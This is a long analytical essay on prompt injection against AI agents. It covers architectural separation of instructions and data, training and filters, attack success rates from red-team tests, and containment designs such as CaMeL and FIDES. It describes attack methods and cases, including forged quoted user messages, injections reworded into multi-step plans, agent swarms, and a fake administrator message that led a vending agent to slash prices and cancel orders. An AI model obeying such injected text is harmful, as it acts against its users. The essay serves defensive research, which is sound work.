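Neither proof rules out a model that attackers could fool so rarely that it would be secure enough for any business. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an attacker has a "non-zero probability" of fooling any learned classifier whose only input is a single stream of tokens, but that probability could be one in ten or one in a trillion trillion. Encryption also has a non-zero chance of failing, yet nobody worries that a thief will guess a random 128-bit key at the first attempt, because the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

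Experiments provide the evidence that attacks take little effort. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that if separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can find the exceptions with an optimiser, a program that keeps adjusting the text until the attack works. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) attacked models that developers had trained to ignore instructions in data, and concluded that this training does not withstand a strong attacker who has the model's weights. Such an attacker can calculate how each change to the text affects the model, whereas someone emailing a commercial assistant usually has to learn this from its replies or actions.

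### Models with a separate channel for the source

Several groups have changed the model so that the application can label each token as instruction or data. The labels are separate from the text, so a stranger who writes an email cannot change how its tokens are labeled.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two possible embeddings. Tokens in instructions keep the usual one. For tokens in data, the software splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). "Send" in an email therefore starts out with different numbers from "send" in the user's request.

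With ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but the models still followed some of the injected instructions. Averaged over six models, the share of attacks that worked fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they want, yet its results show that a model can still follow instructions in the data even when its internal representations perfectly distinguish the two.

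Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single exchanges without tools. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The adapted model could hardly use tools, completing 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others.

Their own method works on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. A model has many attention heads, some of which matter more than others for following instructions. Shilov and colleagues give each head a few gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. If a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between the user's request and a stranger's instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the shares to 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend closely to the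 email, so the model can summarise it. Llama 3.3 70B needs only 46,080 gate values, which the model learns in training.

The researchers then trained language models to write injections and tested them on 100 new attack goals. The table gives the share of goals that the most successful attacker achieved. SecAlign, the comparison method, trains a model to ignore injected instructions without changing its architecture.

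| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Attackers with access to the weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds improving an attack on the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The attack succeeded in half the test cases, though it needed roughly three times as much computing to do so as it did against the undefended model. By comparison, adding two bits to an encryption key makes guessing it four times as much work.

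The gates also had drawbacks. On one of four agent benchmarks, the gated Llama completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 33.7% without gates. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to report suspicious emails, it flagged 11.0% of the injections without gates and 3.1% with them. The gates seem to make the model overlook attacks as well as disobey them, which is a problem for firms that want to detect attacks.

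Other designs have similar limits. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) annotates text through a channel separate from its tokens. An attacker with access to the model's weights broke 36 of 50 test items. After the researchers trained the model against such attacks, the same method broke 7, and in most of those the model was not obeying the injection. A new attack designed for the retrained model might do better. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) feeds the source of each token into the attention calculation at every layer, but this disrupts what the model has already learned, so it has to relearn ordinary tasks.

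### What separation would leave unsolved

Users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in data, such as a client's request for a contract. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, which often means following someone else's instructions. Strict separation would block these instructions along with the attacks. Researchers also have not agreed on what a model should separate, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* lists a precise definition among the open questions.

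An attack can also work without instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the assistant should pay depends on whether that statement is true. Suppose a genuine email and a forged one give the assistant the same evidence, and it pays with probability *p*. It then pays the forger with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so an assistant that pays 90% of genuine requests also pays 90% of forged ones.

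This theorem applies to any model, including one with perfect separation, but only when the assistant cannot check the claim. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's records, it has different evidence for the two emails. How often the problem arises therefore depends on what the company lets the assistant verify.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 150 scenarios, the user had asked only for something like a summary, and an attacking model could try up to 45 emails. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted part of the thread. The developer's prompt made this easier by telling the assistant to act without asking when sending seemed appropriate. A reliable source label might stop the forgery, since the quoted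 message would carry the same label as the rest of the stranger's email. It would not stop the planted message about Northfield Paper, because the user wants the bank details and the message supplies false ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also warns about bad data that ends up in a tool call.

### What would settle the matter

One way to show that separation is possible would be to prove that untrusted text cannot change which tools a particular model calls, or whom it writes to, unless the user has allowed it. The model would also have to remain useful for work such as handling email. Learned gates cannot provide such a proof because they only reduce attention without blocking it. An architecture that blocks some paths completely might, but the assistant could need those paths.

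Without a proof that a model can reliably separate instructions from data, the best evidence would be a large model that has separate channels for the two and withstands years of attack by people who have its weights. A successful attack would have to take millions of times more effort, not just three times more, and the tests would have to include long tasks in which the model uses tools.

A proof that separation is impossible would have to show that attackers can fool any useful model with little effort, even one with labels they cannot forge. Neither of the 2026 proofs about shared representations and filters comes close to this. David C wrote only that a complete fix may never arrive, and the evidence supports that better than it supports Schneier's word "impossible".

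## How far training and filters have cut prompt injection

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, so the case for training and filters rests on measured attack success rates. These rates have fallen a lot since 2025 for the best models. But rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 99%, and much of that variation comes from how hard the testers attacked and what they counted as a success.

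### Training and detection

Developers harden a model by training it on tasks in which an email, web page or other tool result contains an injection. As in OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, the reward depends on both resisting the attack and doing the user's task. In *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the model gains 2 points at each step for recognising and refusing the attack, or loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task, or loses 2.5 for wasting the step. A model that refuses the attack and continues the task therefore scores 3.2, one that refuses but drops the task scores −0.5, and one that obeys the attacker while also helping the user scores −6.8.

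Detection relies on separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier examines the model's next tool call and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. In the email assistant, a probe might flag the stranger's message, and the classifier might stop the assistant from forwarding the contract. If each program independently missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get past both. But the misses are probably related, because an injection that reads like routine business can also lead to a tool call that looks routine.

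Filters also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will interrupt users 10,000 times in a million such messages, so developers can't just make it as strict as possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a new set of filters had a false alarm rate 15 times lower on real traffic than the old set. In tests of that model as a browser agent, attacks got through in 3 of 389 scenarios with the new filters and in 1 with the old ones. A difference that small could be chance, but a developer might expect filters that interrupt users less often to miss a few more attacks.

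### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Early tests used a fixed list of attacks. The most popular, AgentDojo (2024), gives an agent simple tools and places a prepared injection in one tool's output. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), such attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, showed that a low attack success rate gives little assurance that a defence is secure. It tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. A language model proposed variations on an injection and used the results to revise them. As Kurakin and colleagues recount, the attacks got past all twelve defences, and success rates that had been close to zero rose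 above 90%. In the same month, another group trained an attacking model by trial and error, and its injections worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, then among the strongest models available.

A small experiment by Yang and colleagues helps to explain the collapse. They reworded 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool it targeted. The originals demanded a sensitive action outright, while the new versions worked it into a plausible series of steps, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. The number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections. It rose from 7 to 16 against the filter PIGuard and from 4 to 26 against another filter, TSGuard. The defences had partly learned what injections usually look like, so they stopped fewer attacks that looked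 different.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained their own model in repeated rounds. In each round, a search program looks for injections that still work on the current model, and the model then trains on them. This cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2% on three standard benchmarks, and the model still completed 77.9% of tasks when nobody was attacking it. The result is encouraging, but those benchmarks consist mainly of blunt attacks, and Yang and colleagues warn that a low rate on them "certifies less than it appears to".

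Anthropic has run into the same problem with its own tests. In one of them, the model operates a computer through the screen while an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan plants injections. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack when it reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. With 200 attempts per scenario, the new attacker succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios, which suggests that the earlier 0% rate was partly due to a weak attacker.

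Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, did only slightly better against the stronger attacker. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts again succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with filters on. In coding tasks, however, Anthropic found that none of the 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against the same model. A firm therefore can't assume from a low rate in coding that the model will be as hard to fool when it works with a browser or an inbox.

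### The public competition and the models that came after it

In a public competition run by Gray Swan, human attackers planted prompt injections for agents from several leading developers and kept finding ones that worked (Dziemian et al., March 2026). Developers now rerun the successful attacks on each new model.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on scenarios from the late 2025 round. GPT-Red works under limits meant to resemble those of a real attacker. It can change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and try its attack on the target a limited number of times before submitting a final version. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept whole categories of task out of training, including coding with tools.

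GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection varies by test. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the competition, none of them worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4% succeeded. Across sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Errors in automatic grading account for some of those failures, but the hardest attacks clearly still worked fairly often. GPT-5.6 was also trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

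GPT-Red also attacked a working product, the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent chats with customers, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone who can buy or imitate a product can practise attacking it as GPT-Red did, which weakens Anthropic's argument that real attackers usually can't practise on their target.

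Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a newer set of competition attacks, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The set has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. All aim at serious harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed with one attempt and with 15. The last column gives the success rate to expect if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

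| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, is the rate within 15 attempts. OpenAI published a figure of under 4% in the same month, but that was an average over single attempts. Anthropic's single-attempt figure for Sol, 3.1%, is close to OpenAI's, although the attacks were different. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. Muse Spark, the best model from another company, had a rate of 16.5%.

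Anthropic has an interest in a table that puts its own models first, though it tested them without filters, while the other companies' models may have had some. A more important limitation is that people wrote these attacks for other models, and nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 reacted. The 2.0% is therefore the rate for a strong but fixed set of attacks, not for an attacker who adapts.

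### Why repeated attempts matter less than the formula implies

For Opus 5, where a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives a 3.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The measured rate was lower, and rounding can't explain the difference. Even if the true rate for one attempt were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

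A better explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 98 of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and that each attempt on the other two works 10% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.2%. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the attacker has a 79% chance of breaking each weak one, so the average rises to 1.6%. It can't exceed 2%, no matter how many more attempts the attacker makes.

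In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario, 2,800 in all. Overall, 0.54% of them worked, or about 15, but the rate in the weak scenario was about 7.5%. If the successes had been spread at random, attacks would have worked in about nine scenarios. A firm may be able to find its weak task and withdraw it, but an attacker who finds it first will concentrate on it.

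Anthropic ran three tests with attackers who refined their injections by trying them on models. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. The filters were probes in the first two tests and the full auto mode in the browser test.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no filters | Scenarios broken, no filters | Successful attempts, filters on | Scenarios broken, filters on |
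|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The improvement within one generation is large. In the browser test without filters, attackers had broken 81 of the 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8. Filters helped most where Anthropic used both kinds. In computer use, the probes did not change the number of scenarios broken. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so an attacker with direct access to Opus 5 might have broken more than 13 scenarios.

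In the browser test, professional attackers made 1,290 attempts and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, because a rate that high would produce no successes in 1,290 attempts about 5% of the time. Ten attempts on the same scenario are not really independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger. Anthropic also does not specify whether the attackers could practise against auto mode or only against the bare model. If they never saw which messages the probes flagged, they could not rewrite those messages to avoid detection.

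A more capable model does not always resist prompt injection better. Without filters, attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 but in only 9 against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces models from November that improve on their predecessors in coding, reasoning and vision. A firm that upgrades for those improvements still has to check the injection results separately.

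### A swarm of attacking agents

By autumn 2026 the competition attacks had become much less effective, and fewer than 1% of them worked against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a harder test to find out whether prompt injection had been solved for the leading models or testers had run out of ideas.

It has 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent has tools from two unrelated fields but needs tools from only one of them for its task. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for recording health data. The attacker can add text to what the last booking tool returns, and succeeds only if the agent's next move is to call the right tool to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate, so merely confusing the agent is not enough.

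The goals are deliberately harmless, because a model might refuse to steal passwords even if it would follow most other injected instructions. With harmless goals, the test measures only whether the model keeps to the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful result. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

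The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams, all running on the same model. Each team starts with a different strategy from a set the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. An agent writes an injection, tries it on the target, sees the score and revises it. Agents post notes for their team and can look up other teams' best attempts. Each agent gets 20 attempts, for a total of 320 per scenario. The researchers switched off Google's external defences and hid the target's reasoning from the attackers.

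The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

| Target | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

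Attacks had broken Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 34 after 320. Its failures were still increasing when the budget ran out, so its resistance had not levelled off at 66%.

Injections succeeded almost everywhere against the three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), although these models do well on ordinary tests of ability. Openness alone can't be the reason, because Gemini 3.6 Flash is closed and did no better. The more likely reason is how much effort each developer has put into training against injections, and Google's own models ranged from 1% to 66% within one family. Still, an open-weight model is harder for a firm to protect. The firm has to supply its own filters, whereas a closed model often comes with the supplier's, and an attacker can download the same model and practise on it indefinitely without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

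How well a model resisted depended heavily on which model attacked it. None of the three weaker Gemini models that ran the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 82% of scenarios against a swarm of its own generation, but in only 31% when Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm. A product that keeps an old model can thus become less secure when attackers get access to a better one.

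Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection may grow along with the models, but their results can also be read more hopefully. Against a swarm running on the same model, resistance over 150 attempts was 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for 4 Argon. By that comparison, defence has kept up with attack since 3.7 Flash, provided that firms move to each new model as soon as attackers do.

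Two further experiments suggest that a determined attacker could do better than the main results. In one, the swarm could read the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this lowered Gemini 4 Argon's resistance over 150 attempts from 100% to 92%, which supports the suppliers' practice of hiding the reasoning. In the other, the swarm started without any strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance was 35% when the swarm could not save successful tricks for later scenarios, and 5% when it could. The researchers published no such test with Gemini 4 Argon as the target, and the 66% comes from a swarm that did not learn between scenarios, as a real criminal would.

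### How 66% and near-zero can both be right

Prompt injection succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios, while under 1% of competition attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measured different things.

Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of working, a success rate of about 0.13% would be enough to break 34% of scenarios in 320 attempts. That is below the 0.2% measured for a single attempt on Opus 5. At 0.2% each, 320 independent attempts would succeed 47% of the time. These calculations do not show which model is stronger, because the swarm's attempts build on one another and the two models faced different tasks. They do show that models with similar resistance can have very different reported success rates if one is measured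 over a single attempt and the other over hundreds.

The competition attacks were also replays of injections that people had written for other models, while the swarm tailored each injection to its target. The competition attacks aimed at obvious harm, which gives a model a second reason to refuse. Nobody has yet run the swarm on the same scenarios with both harmful and harmless goals, so it is unclear how much less often Gemini 4 Argon would have failed if the swarm had asked for something like a stolen password.

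External defences also account for some of the difference. Kurakin and colleagues tried a version of their method against Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's defences switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly malicious goals. Within 25 attempts it broke 6 of the 80, while an older public attack tool broke 2. In the main test, the same model had resisted in only 1% of scenarios. The goals, defences, number of attempts and attacking model all differed between the two tests, so one can't tell which change helped most. But the AgentDojo result is closer to what a customer of the finished product would face from a moderately patient attacker.

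For the email assistant, the replayed attacks represent a criminal who sends one stock message to thousands of companies. A current model with filters will stop nearly all such messages. The swarm represents someone who wants one particular law firm's files and has bought the same assistant to practise on.

### A million hostile messages

Suppose a large email service reads a million hostile messages a year, each with one chance to work. The table applies the measured rates to that number.

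| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser, no filters | 3.70% | 37,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 31,000 |
| Opus 5, competition attacks, no filters | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| Opus 5, browser, with auto mode | 0 of 1,290 | anywhere from 0 to about 2,300 |

The last row matters most for the claim that hardening has solved the problem. A system that blocked all 1,290 attempts could still let through more than two thousand attacks a year.

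The real number would probably be lower. Testers selected the competition attacks because they worked well, and most of what criminals send is likely to be cruder. The supplier can also block a malicious message once it has been noticed, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker who finds an injection that works can send it to everyone. In the one weak scenario of the computer-use test, about 7.5% of attempts worked. A million messages aimed at a task like that would succeed about 75,000 times if nobody intervened.

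### How large a test would have to be

A firm that wants to rely on hardening must first decide how much loss it can accept. If it expects 10,000 hostile messages a year and can accept one serious success in ten years, the success rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success (roughly three divided by the rate), compared with the 1,290 attempts in Anthropic's browser test.

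The attempts would also have to resemble a serious attack. People outside the supplier would attack the product as customers receive it, with all its filters on. They would have their own accounts to practise on and the strongest attacking model available, and would use what they learned from one task in the next. The test would need many different tasks, with harmless goals as well as harmful ones, because 300,000 attempts on a few scenarios that the product handles well could miss one that it handles badly. The testers would also have to report how many honest tasks the assistant completed and how many honest messages it blocked, because otherwise a supplier could pass by making the product useless.

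Anthropic has done something like this on a smaller scale, running live contests in which outsiders attack its newest model for a reward, though the contest for Opus 5 was not ready when the model came out. Given what happened to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a supplier would have to repeat the test whenever a much better attacking model appears. The test would reveal that an assistant falls short much sooner than it could confirm that one is good enough. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of any attack succeeding in the first 3,000 attempts would be only about 3%, so even one success would be a strong sign that the assistant falls short.

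## Whether limits around the model can contain a successful attack

Containment doesn't depend on knowing how often attacks succeed. The hard part is choosing limits that prevent serious harm but keep the assistant useful.

### Excessive agency

Excessive agency comes from too many functions, too many permissions or too little approval. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives advice on each. The 2026 edition keeps the same three causes, according to SC Media.

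Developers often give an assistant extra functions by accident. A developer who wants the email assistant to read mail may choose a ready-made tool that can also delete it, or may forget to remove a tool tried out during development. Developers can also give the assistant too many permissions by connecting it to the file server through a powerful shared account instead of the user's own. OWASP suggests removing functions and permissions the task doesn't need, and limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given period. The message limit wouldn't stop the first theft, but the firm might notice before many more occur.

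These measures also help when nobody is attacking, since a model can misread a request and delete the wrong folder. But they are not enough for our assistant. Its job is to read mail from strangers, search the user's files and send messages, and the user is allowed to do all three. Unless the user approves every message, the remaining limits have to depend on what the model has just read.

One such limit, favoured by David C, reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such protections to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads data from a less trusted source drops to that source's trust level and can no longer change anything above it.

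If David C's rule applied to a whole session, one email from a stranger would block the file search for all the other messages. Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, apply the rule more narrowly by having one model read strangers' text and another choose actions.

### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed two years earlier. In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its results under names such as `$summary1`, which the privileged model can pass around without seeing the results.

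Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. If the quarantined model has to find a client's address in a document, an injection in the document can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the file to that address, even though it never read the injection.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the repair with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting. In simplified form, CaMeL handles the request like this:

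1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter attaches tags to the address that record where it came from and who may read it.
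4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool call and the tags and allows or denies the call. This address came from an email, so the message goes out automatically only if the address is already on a trusted list. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

If the email also says to forward a contract, the contract isn't forwarded, because the program has no line that searches for files. An injection can still make the quarantined model return a wrong address, so the fourth step checks where the address came from.

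### How FIDES uses labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model decide its next step as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When a text *z* draws on two others, *x* and *y*, the software works out its labels by two rules:

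- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), meaning only the people who may read both.

A firm can then set a policy that allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. It can also set a policy that allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data used to produce it.

In a simple version of this system, the conversation takes on the labels of everything in it, so a single stranger's email makes all of it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text into variables that the planner can use without seeing their contents. The planner may open a variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and loses access to many tools. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A choice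 among *n* fixed options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is far too little to contain an instruction. A firm's policy can therefore treat such answers as safe.

### The morning mail under FIDES

Suppose the user asks the assistant for the usual summary and for replies to anything urgent. The new mail includes a client's question about when their contract expires. It also includes a message from a stranger, who says it is urgent and tells the assistant to reply with the full text of the same contract. The firm allows messages only to people authorized to read everything in them.

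1. The software fetches the mail, labels the subjects and texts untrusted and hides them in variables. The planner sees the senders' addresses, provided the mail server has authenticated them.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no for each email: does it need an urgent reply? The stranger's message gets a yes, as the stranger intended.
3. For each urgent email, the quarantined model picks search terms, the software searches the user's files with them, and the quarantined model drafts a reply from the email and the files. The draft to the stranger contains the whole contract.
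4. The software compares each recipient with the readers of the draft. The client's email has the readers {user, client} and the contract has {user, partner, client}, so the reply to the client has {user, client} and goes out. The stranger's email has {user, stranger}, so the reply to the stranger has only {user}, and the software blocks it.

The stranger fooled the quarantined model twice but still did not get the contract. The client also got an answer under the plan, but would not have under the simple rule about privileges.

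An attacker can still use an email to get the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, and the false bank details from Northfield Paper would still reach the user. The labels also have to be right. Someone at the firm must record who may read each contract, and if the user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the software treats it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it.

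Labels also track data more reliably than they track decisions based on that data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of a plan that takes one of two paths depending on an answer drawn from secret notes. Even if every message passes the policy, an outsider who sees which path the plan took learns one bit about the notes. Stealing a 128-bit key this way would take at least 128 such leaks, but one is enough to reveal whether a company is about to be sold. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because preventing it would mean blocking almost every visible action after the assistant had read anything secret.

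### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many applications do not need an interpreter or labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all meant to prevent untrusted input from triggering any consequential action after an agent has read it. Two are Willison's pair of models and a program written in advance, as in CaMeL. The other four are simpler.

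| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Ask for an action that is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map and reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns, say, only yes or no. | Get a malicious document counted as an invoice |
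| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply. | Plant text in the data that the reply uses |

An action selector would suit a support chatbot that only has to find an order or open the password page, but not our assistant, which has to write new replies.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind map and reduce. The quarantined model may pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. In a shopping agent that uses customer reviews, for example, the quarantined model returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Each review therefore has only 121 possible results, or just under seven bits, which is too little for an attacker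 to fit in an instruction such as "buy this one instead". The researchers also keep lists short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

Jacob and colleagues' method stopped every injection in their three case studies, but a seller can still post fake reviews that earn scores of ten. The researchers don't try to stop attacks that rely on false information. A shopper may not care much whether the attack was an injection or a fake review, since either ends with a bad purchase.

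### What the limits cost

Costa and colleagues measured how policies affect attack success and task completion on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without policies, 152 injections worked against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, but none worked when policies were applied. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. In the middle column, labels apply to the whole conversation. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

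| Tasks | No protection | Labels on the whole conversation | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, an old model that often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models should do better. But a better model can't recover the tasks that the policy is meant to block. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. Once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks the payment.

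CaMeL lost less task performance. Narisetty and colleagues report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kinds it aims to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At that rate, a morning summary's input would cost about 17 cents instead of six.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons make labels look worse than they are. An undefended agent scores well on a benchmark because it can do anything without asking, whereas real products ask the user before most consequential actions. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed if it had to ask before any action it could not show was safe. They also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account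 when planning. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals needed, all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels on the whole conversation | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
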